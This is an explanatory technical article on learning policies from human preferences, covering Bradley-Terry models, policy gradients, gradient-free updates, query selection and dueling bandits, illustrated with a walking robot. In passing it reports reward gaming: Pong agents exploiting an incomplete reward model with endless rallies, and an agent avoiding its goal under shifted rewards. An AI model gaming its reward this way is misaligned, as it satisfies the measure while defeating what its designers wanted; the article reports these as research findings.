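# Learning Policies from Human Preferences, With and Without Gradients

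## Policies, preferences and missing gradients

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model learns how to act by trial and error. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Usually a designer writes a reward function, which gives each action a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the total score. In preference-based learning, a person instead picks the better of two behaviours, and the algorithm has to improve the policy from many such choices.

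The reason for the change is that good reward functions are hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly criticises numerical rewards because experts have to tune them by hand. Demonstrating the task is an alternative, but few people can demonstrate a gait for a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own, although they can still recognise a good one.

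### One robot, two walks

A two-legged robot crossing a living room might read its joint angles and body tilt twenty times a second. These readings make up the state, and the commands it then sends to its motors are the action. The robot's policy determines which action it takes in each state. The policy is written π(a | s; θ), the probability of action a in state s, where θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the connection weights in a neural network. Some policies have no adjustable parameters, and some always choose the same action in a given state.

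A trajectory is the record of states and actions from one complete crossing, and a segment is a short stretch of that record. The robot's owner watches walk A and walk B and prefers A, which gives one comparison. She could also have called it a tie. The judge is whoever or whatever supplies the comparisons. It may be a person or an AI model, and in many experiments it is a simulation with a hidden reward function, which can supply as many comparisons as needed.

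Most of the theory assumes that the owner's choice depends on a number, the return r(A) of each trajectory A. This is the total reward she would have given the trajectory if she could have written down her reward function. The learner never observes it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length survey, defines the return as a sum in which later rewards count for less. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) allows the return to be any function of the complete trajectory, which suits an owner who cares about how the whole walk looks.

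The same policy produces a different walk each time, because the robot starts in a slightly different posture or catches the edge of the carpet. The value of a policy is its average return over many trajectories, and the aim of learning is to find a policy with high value. But a comparison covers only two particular walks, so a poor policy can win one by luck.

### From returns to preferences

A link function connects the hidden returns to the visible choices. It takes the difference between two returns and gives the probability that the judge prefers the first trajectory. Zhang and Ying require that it stay between 0 and 1, that it rise strictly with the difference, and that it equal one half when the returns are equal. The usual choice is the logistic function, and the assumption that judges behave this way is the Bradley-Terry model:

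P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose walk A has a return of 3 and walk B a return of 2. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, so the owner would pick A in about 73 of 100 showings. If B is instead a stumble with a return of 0, the difference is 3 and the probability rises to 0.95.

Zhang and Ying trace the reasoning behind the logistic link to work from the 1920s on how people choose. In this model, each option has a utility that all judges share, plus random noise that varies from judge to judge, and each judge picks the option with the larger total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the link function is logistic. Normally distributed noise gives the Probit model instead, whose link function is the cumulative normal curve. Both models are often accurate when the options are close in utility, so the choice between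 them matters little for most purposes.

A learner uses the formula backwards, to infer returns from judgements. If a share p of judgements favours A, then r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)), so 80 votes out of 100 imply a difference of about 1.39. The judgements determine only differences between returns, because adding ten to every return leaves every probability unchanged. This is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled their predicted rewards to an average of zero. The unit of return also depends on the judge. If two owners had identical tastes but one judged more carefully, that owner's returns would appear more widely spread.

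The model also overestimates how reliable human judges are. As the difference grows, the predicted chance of a wrong choice approaches zero, but people still occasionally press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the judge answers at random, which lowers the 0.95 above to 0.91.

Ranking policies by how often their walks win comparisons can give the opposite order from ranking them by average return, even when the judge is perfectly honest. Suppose a brisk policy's walks have a return of 1 nine times in ten and a return of −20 the tenth time, when the robot falls down the stairs, while a cautious policy always shuffles across with a return of 0. The brisk policy has the lower value, −1.1 against 0. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model it wins about 66 per cent of comparisons, because a fall loses only one comparison, however low its return.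 Zhang and Ying avoid this in principle by asking for several judgements of each pair of trajectories and converting the share of votes back into a difference in return before averaging.

### What a policy gradient needs

If θ is a list of numbers, the gradient of the value is the list of its derivatives with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the value fastest. This gradient seems at first impossible to compute from preferences, because the value depends on the physics of the room and the owner's taste, and nobody can differentiate either.

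The derivation in Murphy shows why this does not matter. Write τ for a trajectory with states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …. Its probability is a product:

P(τ; θ) = P(s₁) × Πₖ P(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ) × π(aₖ | sₖ; θ)

The factor P(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ) is the environment: the chance that the robot ends up in a given posture after a given motor command. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy terms in that sum contain θ. The derivatives of all the others are zero. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the gradient of the value J(θ) becomes an average over trajectories:

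∇J(θ) = E[ r(τ) × Σₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ; θ) ]

This is the policy-gradient identity. The environment's dynamics no longer appear in it, although we still have to run the robot to collect trajectories. The return is just a number that multiplies the gradient, so the process that produces it doesn't have to be smooth. We only need to differentiate the log-probability of the policy's actions.

For example, suppose the robot makes only one decision, taking a long step with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and a short step otherwise. With respect to θ, the derivative of log p is 1 − p, and that of log(1 − p) is −p. At θ = 0, p is ½. If the long step has a return of 2 and the short step 0, the identity gives ½ × ½ × 2 + ½ × (−½) × 0 = ½. Differentiating the expected return 2p directly gives 2p(1 − p), which is also ½.

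Now hide the returns. The owner sees each walk next to a fixed reference walk with a return of 1, and the learner records 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. By the Bradley-Terry formula the long step wins with probability 0.73 and the short step with probability 0.27. With these wins in place of the returns, the average is ¼ × (0.73 − 0.27), or about 0.12. The number is smaller but still positive, so θ goes up and the robot lengthens its stride, although the learner has seen nothing but wins and losses. (Strictly, this update climbs the win rate and not the value, with the risk that the brisk policy illustrated.)

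With this identity, an estimate from whole sampled trajectories varies a great deal from one batch to the next. Murphy devotes several pages to ways of reducing this noise, such as subtracting a typical return from each observed one. The identity also requires that the policy assign probabilities to its actions and that these probabilities change smoothly with θ.

Experiments support the algebra. Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods to train neural-network policies on eight simulated robotics tasks. The rewards were predicted by a reward model, a function fitted to the comparisons. They chose policy gradients partly because these methods work well when the reward keeps changing as new comparisons arrive. With 700 comparisons, the policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, a task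 with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to collect.

Policy gradients can be estimated from preferences alone, without a reward model. *SP3O* (2026) does this by comparing segments, and proves that under mild assumptions the resulting gradient matches the one from comparisons of full trajectories up to a constant factor.

### Three ways to lack a gradient

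People who choose gradient-free methods often say that their problem "has no gradient". The phrase can describe three different situations, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

**The judge or the environment has no derivative.** The owner cannot say how much her approval would grow if the left knee bent one degree further, and the robot's motion changes abruptly when a foot strikes the floor. This is usually harmless because the policy-gradient identity uses neither derivative. But the policy must still be learned from samples, which is a problem when each sample is a walk by a real robot that may break.

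**The policy has no derivative.** Murphy's examples are programs and functions with internal switches such as if-then branches. Suppose the robot follows the rule "if the body tilts forward by more than 5 degrees, step; otherwise stand still". Raising the threshold to 5.1 doesn't change the action at a tilt of 3 or 8 degrees, but at 5.05 degrees the robot now stands still instead of stepping. For any given tilt, the derivative with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the one point where the action switches, so it never shows which way to move the threshold. A decision tree is a chain of such tests and has the same problem. In a program, the change may be a new line of code, which can't be added gradually. Murphy's remedy is to try alternatives and keep what works. He also gives a reason to do this with smooth policies, which is that gradient methods can get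 stuck at a poor solution that no small change improves.

A neural network that picks one action with certainty is easier to handle than the policies in this group, although it also has no action probabilities to differentiate. Adding a little random noise to its motor commands turns it into a policy with smooth probabilities, and the identity applies again.

**The gradient exists, but the user cannot compute it.** A company may offer a language model only through an interface that accepts and returns text. The model is differentiable from end to end, but a customer without the weights cannot compute its gradients and can vary only the prompt, unless the company sells training as a service. The robot's small chip may be able to run its network but not train it. Training normally relies on backpropagation, which carries derivatives backwards through the network and has to keep intermediate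 results in memory. Zhang and Ying point to earlier work on language models that avoided this memory use by switching to zeroth-order methods, which estimate a direction of improvement from small random changes to the parameters. The robot's owner could do the same, since she can write new weights to the chip and watch what happens, but the customer of the closed model cannot.

### Where the methods came from, and the routes they opened

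Gradient-free updates date from the start of the field, though comparisons did not strictly require them. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) set up a loop in which a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, an algorithm fits an estimate of the return to the rankings, and the robot uses that estimate to pick the next policy to demonstrate. The estimate depended on how much time the robot spent in each kind of sensor and motor state, not on the 121 weights of its network, so Akrour and colleagues had no gradient to follow in the weights. They used an evolution strategy, which tries a population of varied parameter settings and moves towards the better ones. In a simulated maze, the robot reached its goal after 39 demonstrations on average, against 140 when the search relied on the expert's preferences without the learned estimate.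 Akrour and colleagues could also have used a policy gradient if their policies had been noisy instead of deterministic. At the same conference, Cheng et al. (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, used preferences in a different scheme, in which trial runs show which actions to favour in each state. Zhang and Ying count work from 2014 among the early evolutionary searches guided by preferences. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues extended the reward model to deep networks. Earlier experiments by Akrour's group had dealt with up to four degrees of freedom, while the new ones had dozens and also included Atari games. Judges compared clips of one or two seconds instead of whole trajectories, so about a hundred times as many comparisons took less than ten times as many hours.

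The simplest of three approaches is to choose among existing policies. If the robot's maker ships six gaits, the owner can compare them until she finds the one she likes. This works whether the gaits are neural networks or hand-written code, but she can't get a gait better than the best of the six.

Gradient training can go beyond any starting set, provided that the policy assigns smooth probabilities to its actions and the user has access to the weights and enough memory for backpropagation. Where those conditions hold, it is the natural default. Gradient-free updates place fewer requirements on the policy. A person or program changes a weight, a threshold, a line of code or a prompt, then keeps or rejects the change based on comparisons. However, these updates need more judgements. In Zhang and Ying's analysis of their zeroth-order method, every term of the error bound grows with the number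 of parameters, so gradient-free updates are far more promising for a controller with five thresholds than for a network with millions of weights.

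## Asking people to compare behaviour

Whichever route she takes, the robot's owner has to watch the robot walk, and how much the learner gets from an hour of her time depends on what she is asked to do. She could compare, score or rank the walks, and she could watch complete crossings or short clips. Someone also has to decide which walks or clips she sees.

### Scores, pairs and rankings

Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons mainly because people find it hard to use a scale consistently, even though a mark out of ten seems to carry more information than a choice between two walks. They also tested comparisons against perfect scores in simulation, fitting one reward model to the true total reward of each clip and another to comparisons. On the robotics tasks comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to fit. On Atari games,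 where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

AI judges have trouble with rating scales too. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) collected 2,046 text descriptions of how a simulated lunar lander's flight continued from a given moment. Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked groups of them, or compared them in pairs. Yu counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the lander's true return from that moment, and a tie as half correct.

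| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

Comparing or ranking beat scoring by 7 to 10 points, and the gap was wider for the stronger judge. Much of the gap arose because many descriptions got the same score. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half the pairs tied. Excluding ties, Flash-Lite's scores were right about 63 per cent of the time, close to its rankings, although the remaining pairs were probably easier to judge.

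Even 66 per cent looks poor when guessing would give 50. Yu traces much of the shortfall to the reward function. When only one of two landers crashed, both judges ranked the pair correctly essentially every time. When one came to rest and the other ran out of time, the judges agreed with the reward in only 62 to 66 per cent of cases. But in 76 per cent of those time-outs, the lander was already standing still on both legs and missed the landing bonus only because its engines were firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't say the engines had to be off.

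Ranking eight runs compares all 28 pairs in one answer, so it is the most efficient format for an AI judge that can read all eight at once. It is harder for a person, who has to keep eight videos in mind. The 28 comparisons also provide less information than 28 separate judgements, because misjudging one run can affect all seven pairs that include it.

### Ties

Christiano and colleagues let judges prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that they could not compare them. They discarded the last kind of answer and kept the ties, fitting the reward model by minimising

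loss = −[μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)]

Here P is the predicted probability that the judge prefers clip A, and μ is 1 if she chose A, 0 if she chose B and ½ for a tie. For a tie, the loss is lowest at P = ½, so training on it moves the two predicted returns closer together. Ties are therefore useful for training, as long as they are not too common. If the interface forces a choice, the judge has to guess, and her guesses average out to the same ½ only after many repetitions.

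*Residual Reward Models* (2025) nevertheless discouraged ties. Its five volunteers could consult each segment's true total reward, displayed above the video, when they were unsure. In some pairs the higher-scoring segment looked clumsy or indirect, and most volunteers chose the other one, so they were not simply choosing the higher number. But a real application has no such number to display, and the study can't show how people would have decided the close cases without it.

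### Whole runs or short segments

A complete crossing shows the owner everything that counts towards the return. But it takes a long time to watch, and one verdict on several hundred actions does not show which of them led to it (the credit assignment problem). A short segment ties the verdict to fewer actions, but it ends before their consequences appear, so she has to guess what happens next.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying put this trade-off into a formula in *SP3O*. Suppose the owner can watch N time steps in total. A pair of segments of length L uses 2L of them, so she can judge N/2L pairs. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

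(1/(1 − γ)) × √(L ln(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes each reward count a little less than the one before. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). The first term is sampling error, which falls as N grows and rises with the square root of L, because longer segments leave fewer pairs. In the second term, ν is the largest mistake the judge can make about the future. It is discounted by γ^(L−1) because the judge's guess only begins at the end of the clip. Longer segments therefore shrink this term, while more viewing time has no effect on it.

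For example, take γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and N = 90,000, and let the judge's guesses be wrong by up to 50 when the largest possible return is 100:

| Segment length | Pairs | Sampling error | Guessing error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,500 | 2.0 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| 100 | 450 | 6.4 | 18.5 | 24.9 |
| 300 | 150 | 11.1 | 2.5 | 13.6 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 20.2 |

The total is lowest at about 335 steps. With a quarter of the viewing time, the best length drops to about 250.

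Assmus and colleagues tested the prediction on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained it with segments of 5, 10 and so on up to 40 steps, at six viewing budgets from a sixteenth of the standard budget to twice that budget, and averaged the results over 4,000 random seeds. The best length rose steadily with the budget. This confirms the predicted direction of the effect but not the bound's numbers, which describe a worst case. The judge was also simulated. It used what the runner actually did next to judge each segment's future, and it voted 50 times on each pair. A person would have to guess what the runner would do next and would be unlikely to vote that many times.

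The formula also counts only the time people spend watching. When Christiano and colleagues timed their judges, they found that people needed a while to understand the situation in a very short clip, whereas for longer clips the time grew in proportion to length. They used the shortest clips for which time was still proportional to length, and people took three to five seconds to answer on average. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. In the Atari game Qbert, the short clips may have been too confusing, since an agent trained on human judgements never got past the first level. For the walking robot, a clip should probably show at least one complete stride.

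### What a judge evaluates

The guessing term assumes that the owner thinks about the future. Most work on reward models instead assumes that she adds up only the rewards inside the clip (the partial return).

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes that a person comparing partial trajectories judges each by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards along it and the return she expects from its final state onwards, V(end). *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) converts bootstrapped returns into choice probabilities with the usual logistic link.

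Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond to regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible from where it began. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is now the return that an optimal policy would collect from that state. A segment made up entirely of optimal actions has zero regret.

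These accounts can imply three different winners. In the following invented example, the robot walks towards the stairs, lingers in the middle of the room, or recovers from a stumble. For simplicity, the judge's expectations match the optimal values.

| Clip | V(start) | Rewards in clip | V(end) | Bootstrapped return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to the stairs | 10 | 2 | −15 | −13 | 23 |
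| Dawdling | 10 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Recovery | 4 | −1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

A judge who counts only the reward collected during the segment prefers the march, even though it ends with the robot about to fall. A judge who also counts the reward expected afterwards prefers the dawdling segment, which starts and ends in a good state. A judge who goes by regret prefers the recovery, because the robot did as well as it could from a bad starting state. The choice of criterion matters in practice because segments usually begin in different states.

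Knox and colleagues tested regret against partial return on comparisons collected through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. People judged a delivery game on a grid, where an agent earned 50 points at its destination, lost 50 if it ran into a sheep, and lost points for each ordinary step. Regret predicted their choices better, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies. But nothing in this game happens by chance, and a person can see the best route. Assmus and colleagues object in *SP3O* that in harder tasks the judge may not know what optimal behaviour looks like. Under their own model, she only has to guess how the policy she is watching will continue. This seems more realistic for a walking robot, whose owner can see that it is about to fall without knowing the ideal gait.

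Other evidence also suggests that people look ahead. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues' judges tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the resulting policy beat one trained by the same algorithm on the game's own score. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to unfinished reasoning, where a preference can reverse if the reader expects a bad continuation.

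If the learner assumes the wrong account, more data may not help. Knox and colleagues prove this with a gamble. A safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one either loses 10 or wins a prize, with equal probability. The risk is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. A judge who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the learner can't tell which action is better, however many of her comparisons it sees. A judge who goes by regret prefers the risky action whenever it was a good bet, even after a loss. Occasional errors make the outcome judge's comparisons more informative, because the learner can use the frequency of errors to estimate how much the outcomes differ.

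Tasks that can end early create another problem. Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long segments has the higher partial return. But the agent now gets +1 for every step, so it avoids the goal for as long as it can.

Comparing complete trajectories removes most of the disagreement between regret and total reward. The two give the same preferences if both runs start in the same state and reach an end, and nothing happens by chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete trajectories because simulated judgements that score segments by partial return do not match human judgements, though this choice makes credit assignment harder.

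The instructions can influence what people judge when they compare behaviour. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or its outcome, so the question should tell them which to judge. On a four-legged robot task, Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright". Training on these people's comparisons produced a better policy than training on simulated comparisons calculated from the true reward.

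### Spreading a fixed number of labels

Suppose the owner can collect only a tenth of the comparisons that a method would ideally use. She could compare a few runs at every time step or many runs at a few time steps. Yu tested both options with a method that starts eight runs from the same state. Each label records which of two runs did better from a given time step onward. Full labelling compares all 28 pairs at every step. One reduced scheme puts each run into one random pair per step, which takes about 15 per cent of the labels. Another compares all pairs at every tenth step, which takes about 10 per cent, and gives the actions in between the same credit.

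Yu ran each scheme with and without a critic. This is a model, trained on the same comparisons, that predicts the winner from the current states alone. Subtracting its prediction keeps an action from getting credit for a good starting position. The table gives the share of the full-budget return that each scheme kept, averaged over ten seeds:

| Task and method | One pair per run, every step (15%) | All pairs, every tenth step (10%) | Both savings (1.5%) |
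|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, no critic | 98% | 102% | 98% |
| LunarLander, critic | 98% | 102% | 100% |
| HalfCheetah, no critic | 81% | 99% | 83% |
| HalfCheetah, critic | 69% | 77% | 64% |

The easier LunarLander task needed hardly any of the labels. On HalfCheetah without the critic, comparing all pairs at every tenth step lost almost none of the return, while comparing one pair at every step lost a fifth of it. Yu explains that a single comparison gives each action a very noisy signal, whereas skipping steps loses little because the rest of a run looks much the same ten steps later.

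Yu reports that the critic loses its advantage at the smaller budgets, possibly because it has too few pairs to train on. But at the full budget, the return on HalfCheetah was 2,196 with the critic and 1,481 without it. If the percentages are simple ratios, keeping 77 per cent would still leave the critic slightly ahead on average.

The labels in this experiment came from the simulator's returns. To give each label, a person would have to watch the rest of both runs, so she would do better to watch eight endings and rank them.

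### Choosing which pairs to show

Active query selection is meant to save human judgements by skipping questions whose answers the learner can already predict. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people those on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), choosing pairs by disagreement helped with some simulated robot-arm tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference to others. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several judges with conflicting preferences, gained only modestly from choosing the most uncertain pairs, and the amount of behaviour each query covered mattered more than the choice of segments.

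These results are weak partly because an answer can be uncertain in two ways. Suppose two reward models both give walk A a 50 per cent chance of winning, because the walks are equally good. The owner is then equally likely to choose either walk. For another pair, one model gives A a 95 per cent chance and the other gives it 5 per cent. The average is again 50 per cent, but her answer will show which model is wrong.

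Expected information distinguishes these cases. It is the entropy (the uncertainty, in bits) of the average prediction, minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. The first pair scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits and the second 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. A rule based only on the average prediction rates both pairs equally and wastes the owner's time on walks she can't tell apart. Expected information can also waste her time if the two models confidently disagree about walks that are in fact nearly equal.

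Pairs that are hard to judge harm training even when nobody selects them on purpose. Yu trained a lander with an AI judge and found that almost all the early comparisons were between two crashes. The judge was right on 53 per cent of close pairs of crashes. The final policies landed in 27 per cent of episodes, compared with 92 per cent for policies trained on error-free comparisons.

Active selection can also gather information that is no use to the policy. The owner might help the learner to distinguish two kinds of fall when a good policy would never produce either. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, therefore look for information about the best policy instead of the whole reward function. They train several reward models, derive a value function V from each, and choose the two trajectories A and B that maximise

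|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

One rule for choosing queries picks the pair on which two value functions disagree most about how much better one behaviour is than the other. With ten queries per task, the average score over seven simulated robot-arm tasks was 83 with this rule, compared with 58 for random pairs and 57 for pairs chosen by reward-model disagreement. The score for inserting a peg rose from 14 with random pairs to 79 with this rule, while the score for pressing a button barely changed.

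Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, combine uncertainty with a preference for strong candidates. They estimate how uncertain the last layer of the reward model is, draw one plausible version of the model, and take its favourite candidate as the first option. The second is the candidate y with the highest score

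J(y) = α × S_spar(y) + (1 − α) × S_var(y)

S_spar is high for candidates with a high predicted chance of winning, and S_var is high for those whose chance of beating the first option is most uncertain. The rule puts both scores on the same scale before adding them. At α = 1 it uses only S_spar, and at α = 0 it uses only S_var.

Cercola and colleagues report the clearest saving on a five-dimensional Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a narrow curved valley. Their method reached the final error of an older one, preferential Bayesian optimisation, 200 queries earlier and with 20 per cent of the full query budget. But the older method also chooses its queries actively, so this comparison doesn't show what active choice adds. A test on a small language model compares the rule with random pairs. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.7 per cent of unseen preferences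 correctly with α = 0.5, against 56.1 per cent for random pairs, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, the best figure was 63.5 per cent against 54.9, but this came from a single run in which the random baseline did worse than it had with less data. The preferences came from another reward model instead of a human judge, and Cercola and colleagues did not measure whether the resulting policy was any better.

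For most projects, random pairs of reasonably long segments are a sensible starting point. Value-based selection is worth trying when the owner can answer only a few questions.

The timing of the questions also matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and policies exploited what it had missed. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this. The researchers asked most often at the beginning, and the rate roughly halved each time the number of completed time steps doubled.

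## Choosing among a fixed set of candidate policies

Suppose the robot's maker has several finished gaits and wants to use customers' comparisons to choose the standard one. The gaits stay fixed, so choosing among them requires no gradient. The candidates could also be prompts for a language model or the current members of an evolutionary search. The choice depends on the win rate for each pair, the share of comparisons in which people prefer a walk by the first gait to a walk by the second.

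### What counts as winning

One candidate beats another if it wins more than half of their comparisons. The Condorcet winner beats every other candidate, and the Copeland winner beats the largest number of others. The Borda winner has the highest average win rate against the others. A Condorcet winner may not exist, but if it does, it is also the Copeland winner.

Even when a winner exists under every definition, the winners can differ. In an example from *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015), candidate c wins 51 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. Candidate b wins 49 per cent of its comparisons with c and all of its comparisons with the rest. The Condorcet winner is c, but with eight candidates its average win rate is 51 per cent, while b's is 93 per cent. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) defends the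 Condorcet winner by arguing that users choosing between the two would prefer it, so how each does against the rest is irrelevant. That argument is weak here because users are almost evenly split between b and c, and most developers would be safer with b.

All three definitions are based only on wins, so any of them can favour the fast gait that sometimes leads to a fall down the stairs. A live product test can be similarly misleading if users reward whatever pleases them at first.

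### Preference cycles

Suppose 100 owners rank gaits A, B and C, and each owner always chooses according to the same ranking:

| Ranking, best first | Owners |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 |
| B, C, A | 30 |
| C, A, B | 40 |

A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. There is no Condorcet winner, and all three gaits tie on the Copeland count with one win each. C has the highest average win rate, 55 per cent, although 60 owners prefer B to C.

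Each owner in this example is consistent, and the cycle comes from pooling their different tastes, an effect that Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) point out in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. A single owner can also produce a cycle if each gait's walks vary in quality, just as there are sets of dice in which each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle, because it gives each option a single reward and always favors the option with the higher reward. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, give this as a reason to train language models directly on win rates.

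Dudík and colleagues' answer is to choose between the policies at random, with probabilities that leave no rival an advantage. They call such a lottery a von Neumann winner. In the example, the probabilities follow from the margins of victory:

- Against A, B loses by 40 points and C wins by 40, so B and C need equal probabilities.
- Against B, A wins by 40 points and C loses by 20, so C needs twice the probability of A.

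The lottery therefore picks A with probability 0.2, B with 0.4 and C with 0.4. Against C, A's loss contributes −8 points and B's win contributes +8, so the lottery breaks even there too.

Such a lottery always exists. In a game where two players each pick a gait and the owners' votes decide who wins, the rules are the same for both players, so neither has a built-in advantage. Von Neumann's minimax theorem therefore guarantees that some lottery over gaits at least breaks even against every opponent. This only rules out a single gait that most owners would prefer to the lottery. Owners may still dislike a robot that changes its walk every morning. A maker who has to ship one gait needs another criterion, such as the average win rate.

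A weakness of the average is that duplicates can change the result. If the maker adds an exact copy of B to the list, A's average rises to 57 per cent and C's falls to 50, so A becomes the Borda winner. A also becomes the Copeland winner, because it now beats two candidates. The lottery only splits B's 40 per cent between the copies.

Most of the evidence on how often cycles occur comes from search engines. Zoghi and colleagues studied 64 rankers, which are rules for ordering search results, with simulated clicks as the preferences. Subsets of every size they drew had a Condorcet winner more than 97 per cent of the time. But larger subsets rarely had a complete, consistent order, so most cycles lay below the winner. Another collection of rankers, in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, had no Condorcet winner at all. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), the Copeland and von Neumann winners overlapped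 in 99.94 per cent of cases, but the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only 51 per cent. The definition of a winner can therefore matter a good deal, and the maker should settle it before seeing the votes.

### How many comparisons two candidates need

Suppose the better of two gaits has a true win rate of p. The maker collects n independent comparisons and picks the gait with more wins. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it gives

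P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

To be right with 95 per cent confidence, the maker sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(20) / (2(p − ½)²) ≈ 1.5 / (p − ½)²

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of comparisons. The bound is cautious because it does not use the exact distribution of the number of wins. Adding up the binomial probabilities of every result in which the better gait fails to get a majority gives much smaller figures:

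| True win rate | Hoeffding's bound | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 29 | 11 |
| 60% | 150 | 67 |
| 55% | 600 | 269 |
| 51% | about 15,000 | about 6,760 |

The exact figures are the better guide for a simple test. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) explains that algorithm designers usually prefer Hoeffding's bound because it gives a confidence interval that is easy to update. The last row is less worrying than it looks, since choosing the wrong policy makes little difference at 51 per cent.

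These numbers assume that the maker fixes n in advance. If the maker instead stops as soon as one gait is two wins ahead, they will pick the worse gait 31 per cent of the time when the better one has a true win rate of 60 per cent. Waiting for a lead of eight reduces the error to 3.8 per cent and takes 37 comparisons on average, compared with 67 for the fixed test. The required lead depends on the smallest margin that matters. At a true win rate of 55 per cent, a lead of eight would still pick the worse gait 17 per cent of the time.

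### Eight candidates and early elimination

Eight gaits form 28 pairs. Suppose the best gait beats each of the others at least 60 per cent of the time, and the maker compares every pair equally often. The best gait must win most of its comparisons against each of the seven others, so an error probability of at most 0.05/7 for each of those pairs keeps the total at or below 0.05. By Hoeffding's bound, 248 comparisons per pair are enough, or 6,944 in total.

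A knockout tournament needs seven contests, and the best gait plays in three of them. The other four don't affect whether it wins. Limiting the error probability to 0.05/3 per contest takes 205 comparisons each, or 1,435 for all seven. Exact binomial calculations would reduce both totals by roughly 40 to 45 per cent. If each contest instead stops when one gait is 11 wins ahead, the tournament takes at most about 650 comparisons on average, and fewer if some gaits are plainly bad.

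The saving depends on orderly preferences. In the three-gait cycle, C wins the tournament if A and B meet first, and A wins if B and C meet first. The survey by Busa-Fekete and colleagues describes a knockout method whose number of comparisons grows only linearly with the number of candidates. Its guarantee requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. Every set of rankers in Zoghi and colleagues' experiments violated this condition.

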